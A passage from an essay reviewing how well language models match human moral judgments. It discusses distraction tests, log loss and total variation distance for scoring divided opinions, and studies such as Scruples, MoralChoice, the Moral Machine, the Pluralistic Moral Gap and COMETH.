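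That possibility deserves more weight than the researchers give it. If eight features in a list match at 0.86 and a ninth, irrelevant one matches at only 0.60, the average is still 0.83. A model could add the homeowner's religion to its list of moral considerations and lose only 0.03. The comparison with unrelated vignettes is also an easy test, because two lists about the same story will have more in common than lists about different stories. There is no baseline score for the same plain vignette answered twice. A score of 0.85 with distractions would mean the distractions had almost no effect if the baseline were 0.87, but a considerable effect if it were 0.97. The researchers collected three answers to each version of each vignette, so they could calculate the baseline from those.

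Kilov and colleagues point out that a model which always produced the same generic list would get a perfect score. GPT-5.4 wrote their vignettes from themes written by Claude Opus 4.6, and both models were among those tested. The results make it fairly likely that ordinary irrelevant details don't cause recent models to fail. They don't show that these models would now beat lay people on Ethan's visit, since nobody repeated that comparison.

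Lazar goes further in Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He thinks that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and that the best way to see this is to give a very capable model a favourite hypothetical or a personal dilemma. A reader's own dilemma is new, but the reader judges the answer by how convincing it sounds. In response to people who prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a columnist's, May argues that one can perform well without understanding. Zhu and Lazar's comparison of models' criteria with philosophers' is better controlled, but it covers only the listing of considerations.

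### Mistakes that a model of people should make

If Lazar is right, a system that reasons better than the median human would for that reason be a poor model of the median human. Kilov and colleagues make the point with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would have to reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics.

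People's moral behaviour also seems to depend on irrelevant things. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so, and others that linked disgusting smells to disapproval of gay marriage. Critics have questioned whether such experiments are sound, and several measured helping rather than judgment. The order of questions also seems to affect people's answers, which is why Hauser and colleagues compared only their first answers.

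The same result can count for or against a model, depending on its purpose. Let $h$ be the number of points by which a distraction shifts people's judgments, and $m$ the number by which it shifts the model's. The model's error is $|m|$ if it is meant to give moral advice and $|m-h|$ if it is meant to predict human judgment. If a story about a foul smell shifted people by 3 points, a model whose judgments didn't shift would have no error as an adviser and an error of 3 points as a predictor. Llama's shift of 30 points would be a serious error for either purpose.

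A third purpose is to describe moral competence in Chomsky's sense. A theory of competence should ignore the foul smell even if participants don't, because the bad mood it causes affects only performance. As with Mikhail's data, though, theorists would have to decide in advance which influences to discount. Shaw and colleagues accept that what counts as morally irrelevant is open to dispute.

The reasoning that Qwen3-4B wrote out in one of their tests suggests that models can confuse these purposes. After reading about a roommate who doesn't value cleanliness, it considered that the user might be in a bad mood and let this influence its choice. It was predicting, perhaps quite sensibly, what someone in that situation would do, but the question was which action to choose.

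Shaw and colleagues didn't give their stories to human participants, so we don't know whether it was right about people. A simple test would have one group judge the MoralChoice scenarios alone and other groups first read about the picnic, the morning routine or the foul smell. Mood might well change some of the close decisions, but it would be surprising if reading about a bad smell made a third of the people who would normally help a hit-and-run victim choose to leave the victim in the road.

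## Matching human uncertainty and disagreement

Hardly anyone would leave a hit-and-run victim in the road, so a model of human judgment only has to predict one answer to that case. But many moral cases divide people. If 60 per cent of participants permit an act and 40 per cent forbid it, the majority answer leaves out a large minority. A model could predict the majority answer to every case in a study without showing which cases people found easy and which divided them.

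### Scoring a split

Suppose that 60 out of 100 people say an act is permissible. One model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.99, and another gives it 0.60. Both assign the majority answer the higher probability, so a researcher who counts correct verdicts would score them the same.

Log loss tells them apart. (Jin and colleagues reported it for MoralExceptQA under its other name, cross-entropy.) For each person, one takes the probability that the model gave to that person's actual answer, takes the natural logarithm, and changes the sign. The model's score is the average over everyone, and lower is better. If a share $p$ of people permit the act and the model gives permission a probability of $q$, the score is

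$$L(p,q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

A simpler measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For two possible answers, it equals $|p-q|$.

| Probability given to "permissible" | Names the majority answer? | Log loss | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 1.85 | 0.39 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.45 | no | 0.72 | 0.15 |

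Nearly all of the 1.85 comes from the 40 people whose answer the model gave almost no probability. The model in the bottom row predicts the wrong majority answer, but it describes these hundred people far better than the model in the top row. No model can score below 0.67 on this case, because the split itself produces that much loss.

The two measures differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. If the first model raised its probability from 0.99 to 0.999, total variation distance would barely change, from 0.39 to 0.40, but log loss would rise to 2.76. Log loss is therefore better for catching models that rule out answers people give, though total variation distance is easier to interpret.

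### Where a split comes from

A 60–40 split can arise in several ways. All hundred people may be torn, so that each would permit the act on about six days out of ten. Sixty people may firmly permit it while 40 firmly forbid it. Or everyone who understood the story may permit it, and 40 people may have misread it. (Random clicking is a less likely explanation by itself. If everyone else permitted the act, it would take 80 random clickers to produce this split.)

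With one answer per person, these possibilities look identical. Asking people again helps. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ permits the act, and $\bar p$ the average over everyone. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]+\text{var}(p_i)$$

The left side is 0.24 for a 60–40 split. The first term on the right measures how unsettled individuals are, and the second how much they differ from one another. If people answer twice, and their second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, the share who repeat themselves is

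$$R=1-2\,\text{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

If everyone were equally torn, only 52 per cent would repeat their answer when asked again, whereas everyone would if they all had firm views. Suppose 84 per cent do. Then individual uncertainty contributes 0.08 to the variance and stable differences between people contribute 0.16, or two-thirds of the total.

Repeating a question doesn't separate people who are torn from people who misread it, since careless readers will also change their answers. Confidence ratings can help, because a torn person should report low confidence, while someone who missed the word "not" will feel as sure as anyone else. Comprehension questions catch some misreadings, and careless participants also tend to give odd answers to cases that everyone else finds obvious.

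Asking each person about several related cases also helps separate disagreement from uncertainty, because someone with a firm principle should apply it consistently. In Levine and colleagues' fishing study, most of the 350 participants either accepted the new hook all six times or rejected it all six times. That looks much more like stable disagreement than like people being uncertain, though some may just have repeated their earlier answers.

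### The best score a model could get

In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) had models predict how people's moral judgments were divided. They collected 32,766 stories from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 626,714 verdicts from other users. In each verdict, a user blamed the story's author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or asked for more information. The researchers also paired short descriptions of actions and had online workers choose the less ethical one. In one pair, all five workers thought it was worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

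The median story has only eight verdicts, too few to measure its split accurately. So Lourie and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling by imagining an oracle that knows what share of the community would give each answer, but not which members happened to comment. They fitted a distribution of splits to the whole dataset, combined it with each story's verdicts to estimate the plausible true shares, and calculated the oracle's average loss. In simulations where they knew the true ceiling, their estimate of the log loss was off by about 1 per cent at most.

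| Log loss on test cases | Stories, five possible answers | Pairs of actions, two possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.609 | 0.693 |
| Best model | 1.030 | 0.566 |
| Estimated best possible | 0.742 | 0.498 |

The best model seems to have closed about two-thirds of the gap in both columns, but the figure for the stories is flattering. About 54 per cent of verdicts blame the other person and only 2 per cent ask for more information. Anyone who gave those overall shares for every story, without reading any of them, would score roughly 1.13. Measured from there, the model closed only about a quarter of the gap. (Lourie and colleagues list a baseline of this kind at 1.609, which is hard to reconcile with the shares they report.)

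They suggest that the model mainly struggled to follow complicated stories, not to make basic ethical judgments, and its better result on pairs is consistent with that. The model was RoBERTa, which is very small by current standards, so its scores are mostly of historical interest.

A model's uncertainty about people is also different from people's uncertainty about the case. As Lourie and colleagues point out, a prediction of 0.5 could mean that half of the community will choose an answer, or that there is an even chance that everyone will. They changed the model's last layer so that it returned a range of possible splits instead of one. This lowered the loss on the stories from 1.046 to 1.030. But in a separate comparison, an ordinary model trained on the shares of verdicts did as well as the changed model, so the gain probably came from using every verdict instead of only the most common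 one.

Careless answers are hard to separate from real disagreement in practice. Before workers could judge the pairs, they had to pass a check that scored their reliability by how well they agreed with other workers. This removes people who click at random, but it may also remove people with unusual but settled moral views, which would make the remaining answers look more unanimous than the public is. The Reddit verdicts have a different problem, since users can read earlier comments before writing their own.

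### Uncertainty that depends on the wording

Language models can also produce a spread of answers, for equally mixed reasons. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models the MoralChoice survey, which has 680 ambiguous scenarios as well as the clear-cut ones that Shaw and colleagues later used. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

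They put each question in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the two actions, and sampled several answers to each. They measured uncertainty by entropy, $H$, which is zero if a model always chooses the same action and 0.69 if it chooses each half the time. Let $q_z$ be the model's probabilities under wording $z$, and $\bar q$ their average over all six. The total uncertainty splits into two parts, much as it did for people:

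$$H(\bar q)=\text{mean}\big[H(q_z)\big]+\text{differences between wordings}$$

A model that always picks the action listed first would help the mother in half of its answers, and its total of 0.69 would come entirely from differences between wordings. If people were also evenly divided about the case, this model would match them perfectly, but for a reason unrelated to suffering or killing.

Most of the 28 models chose the common-sense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear scenarios, either because their answers changed with the wording of the question or because they were uncertain however it was worded. Some models had definite preferences in ambiguous scenarios, and GPT-4, two early versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed with one another especially often.

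These results are encouraging about the direction of models' uncertainty, but they don't show whether its size is right. Scherrer and colleagues surveyed models, not people, so a scenario they call "ambiguous" could divide people evenly or 80 to 20. Asking a hundred people the same questions would show whether a model's 50 per cent probability of helping the mother matches the share of people who would help her.

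### Stronger preferences than people's

The Moral Machine has human answers that can be compared with those of language models. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2023) turned its dilemmas into text and gave 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2 model, and 10,000 to GPT-4. Most of the models shared people's broad preferences, such as saving humans over pets, but their preferences were often stronger. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extended the comparison to 52 models in 2025.

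Both studies measure a preference by how much a feature changes a character's chance of being saved. A value of 0.6 for humans over pets means humans are saved in about 80 per cent of the relevant dilemmas and pets in 20 per cent. A value of 0.9 means 95 per cent and 5 per cent.

| Preference | People | GPT-4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.6 | over 0.9 |
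| People crossing legally over illegally | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Women over men | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Takemoto describes such decisions as "more uncompromising" than people's. That is true of the population as a whole but may not be true of any particular person. If 80 per cent of visitors always saved the humans and 20 per cent always saved the pets, the population's value would be 0.6 even though nobody compromised. GPT-4 would then match a typical visitor rather well, despite being a bad description of the population. Careless clicking also makes people's preferences look weaker than they are. If one visitor in ten clicked at random, a true preference of 0.67 would be measured as 0.6.

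Researchers could compare models with individuals instead, starting from the personal weights that Kim and colleagues estimated.

Making the models less confident across the board, a standard adjustment in machine learning, wouldn't be enough to match people's preferences. Most of the GPT-4o models had a preference of 0.9 for humans over pets, compared with people's 0.6, but their preference for the young was only 0.2, compared with people's 0.5. Reducing every preference would bring the first figure closer to people's but move the second further away. It also can't reverse a preference, and GPT-4 slightly favoured less fit characters where people favoured fitter ones.

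Some of the apparently strong preferences may have come from misreading the dilemma. When Takemoto asked PaLM 2 why it had saved the smaller group, it often answered that fewer people would die, which is the kind of misreading a careless participant makes.

In the 2025 study, larger models tended to be closer to people among those with published sizes, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Newer versions weren't consistently closer. But the distance compares nine average preferences, so a model could match an average while getting the split wrong on every dilemma. A model that always saved the humans in 80% of the dilemmas and always saved the pets in the rest would match the human value of 0.6, even if people were split 80 to 20 on each one.

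### Agreement when people are divided

Comparing splits case by case avoids this problem. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared them on 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that supplied *Scruples*. They kept only verdicts that the poster's behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable, an average of 32 per dilemma. They asked each model for as many answers as there were human verdicts and measured the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable". With only two possible answers, this difference is the total variation distance.

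To test the models on new cases, the researchers used posts from the second half of 2024, after the GPT models' training data had been collected, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one to remove the forum's style. They kept only the 7 per cent of rewritten posts that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. However, this meant that people judged the original posts while the models judged the rewrites. If the rewriting dropped a detail that had annoyed half the commenters, the model would look wrong even though its text didn't include that detail.

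The average gap between the GPT models' answers and people's was about 0.25, and it was 0.22 for a panel that mixed answers from all the models. The gap was small where people agreed and grew as agreement fell, reaching about 0.3 for the panel on the most divisive dilemmas. The models often gave nearly the same answer every time, usually "acceptable".

The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over levels of agreement from 50 to 100 per cent, so we can easily work out how two very crude predictors would do and use the results to interpret these figures.

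| Predictor | Gap where 90–100% of people agree | Gap where 50–60% agree | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Predicts a 50–50 split every time | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| GPT models | not stated | 0.34 | about 0.25 |
| Panel of models | not stated | about 0.3 | 0.22 |

The top predictor is given the majority's view of every dilemma but nothing about how much people disagree. The one below it isn't given the dilemmas at all. Both get the same average as the GPT models, so the average alone is very weak evidence of what a model has learned. A model that named every majority correctly would also show a gap that widens as people become more divided. The breakdown by level of agreement is therefore the important result, and it shows that the GPT models were much closer to naming a majority than to predicting how people split.

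The gap also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap from 0.34 to 0.25. The higher temperature made the model's answers more varied, and so closer to those of a divided public, without teaching it anything about morality. Giving the model a commenter's age and gender might have reproduced stable disagreement between groups, but it did no better than asking without those details.

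Russo and colleagues then tried a more principled method of producing the disagreement. They extracted the values people mentioned in their explanations, such as honesty or autonomy, and sorted them into 60 types. The models' ten most common values made up 82 per cent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35 per cent of theirs. For every answer, they drew a few values at random, weighted by how often people raised them on that topic, and told the model to judge with those in mind. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and on the most divisive dilemmas it fell from 31 to 5.

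This is closer to a theory of disagreement, since people who care about different things may well reach different verdicts. Using the six moral foundations instead of the 60 values brought no improvement, which is some evidence that the content of the instructions mattered and not just their variety. But the 5-point figure is suspiciously good, because even a model with exactly the right probability would miss an even split by about 7 points on average over 32 independent answers, just as 32 coin tosses seldom give exactly 16 heads. The figure would make sense if the divisive dilemmas had about twice as many answers as the average one, or if the model's answers weren't independent.

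The researchers also took the values from explanations of the same dilemmas they used to measure the improvement. A fairer test would take the values from half of the dilemmas and predict the splits on the other half. This test would also be worth running on current models, since the ones in this study, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind those of 2026.

### Predicting the split on a new case

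In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) built a model that starts from disagreement between people. They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six acts, including stealing, euthanasia and lying to comfort someone. Each of the 101 participants judged 50 scenarios by choosing "blame", "neutral" or "support", so every scenario has about 17 answers.

The model, called COMETH, works in stages:

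1. It sorts the scenarios for each act into clusters with similar splits. If no existing cluster is close enough to a scenario's split, it starts a new one, and it merges clusters that become too similar.
2. A language model reads the clusters and lists features that their scenarios share, such as an armed attacker or food for a family.
3. The language model marks which features each scenario has.
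4. COMETH learns how strongly each feature points to each cluster. It can then assign a new scenario to a cluster from its features alone and predict that people will be split as they were on the rest of the cluster.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Of 17 participants, three (18 per cent) blamed the farmer, four (24 per cent) were neutral and ten (59 per cent) supported him. The averages for the scenario's cluster are 8, 33 and 59 per cent, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.10. The scenario's features also place it in this cluster.

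To test predictions on new cases, Morlat and colleagues held back two of an act's 50 scenarios at a time and learned the weights from the other 48. But they scored only whether COMETH predicted the most common answer. According to the paper's summary, it did so for about 60 per cent of scenarios, compared with about 30 per cent for language models asked directly. The detailed results favour COMETH less clearly, with the language models' averages ranging from 31 to 64 per cent depending on the model and prompt. Qwen 80B, the only language model that always answered in the required format, got about 45 per cent.

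The model was designed to represent disagreement but hasn't yet been tested on predicting it. This test needs no new data, since each cluster already gives a split of answers, which can be scored by log loss against the answers to the held-out scenario. Morlat and colleagues acknowledge that majority labels don't reflect the ambiguity of moral judgments.

The held-out scenarios also seem to have helped build the model. The paper describes the clustering and the list of features as coming before the cross-validation, and some features are as specific as "fruit from stall". Every held-out scenario also had 48 others about the same act. COMETH keeps separate clusters for each act, so it would make no predictions about breaking a promise.

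Another worry is that the researchers chose the threshold for starting a new cluster using artificial samples of 1,000 answers. Chance hardly affects the split in samples that large, but it matters a great deal with 17 answers. Even if a scenario truly belonged to an existing cluster, there would be a roughly one-in-eight chance that its 17 answers differed enough for COMETH to start a new one. Some of the "moral contexts" it finds may therefore result from who happened to answer, although merging clusters will have removed some of these.

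### Whether a theory should explain the spread

A defender of moral grammar could object that the spread in people's answers reflects performance rather than competence, and that the share who give each answer depends on who took part in the study. On this view, expecting a theory of moral knowledge to predict a 60–40 split is like expecting a theory of arithmetic to predict how many schoolchildren get a sum wrong.

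Some of the spread in participants' answers is noise, such as random clicking, that a theory of moral judgment doesn't need to predict. A model that learned to imitate random clicking would get a better log loss without explaining anything.

But carelessness should affect similar stories about equally, and disagreement varies widely between them. In the trolley study by Hauser and colleagues, 89 per cent of participants permitted Denise to turn the train, and 56 per cent permitted Ned to use the man on the loop. If all the dissent about Denise came from random clicking, 22 per cent of participants must have clicked at random, with half of them landing on each answer. If the same share did so for Ned, 58 per cent of the remaining participants permitted his act, so they were still closely split. Ned's story is harder to follow, so misreading may have added some disagreement, but it would have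 to be very common to account for the rest.

Lourie and colleagues cite a similar shift in research on language, where Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that disagreements others had dismissed as noise were a fundamental part of the task.

The pattern of disagreement can also show which considerations conflict. Suppose that people in the property study agree about all six of the original cases but split evenly on both cases of urgent need without permission. Random error would have produced some disagreement in every case. A split confined to those two cases suggests that people give weight to both ownership and need, and that they differ, or are torn, over which matters more when the two conflict. A theory that mentions only permission cannot explain this split.

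People may also disagree because they fill in the facts differently, even if they agree on the principles. For instance, some may assume that the owner would have consented if asked. Researchers can check this with a minimal pair in which one version of the story says that the owner would have refused. If the split disappears in that version, people were disagreeing about whether the owner would have consented rather than about need.

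A theory of individual competence needn't predict the exact percentage of people who accept urgent need as an excuse, because one sample might give 60 per cent and another 70. It should still predict which cases will divide people. It should also predict that people who accept the excuse for taking a boat in a storm will mostly accept it for taking medicine too.
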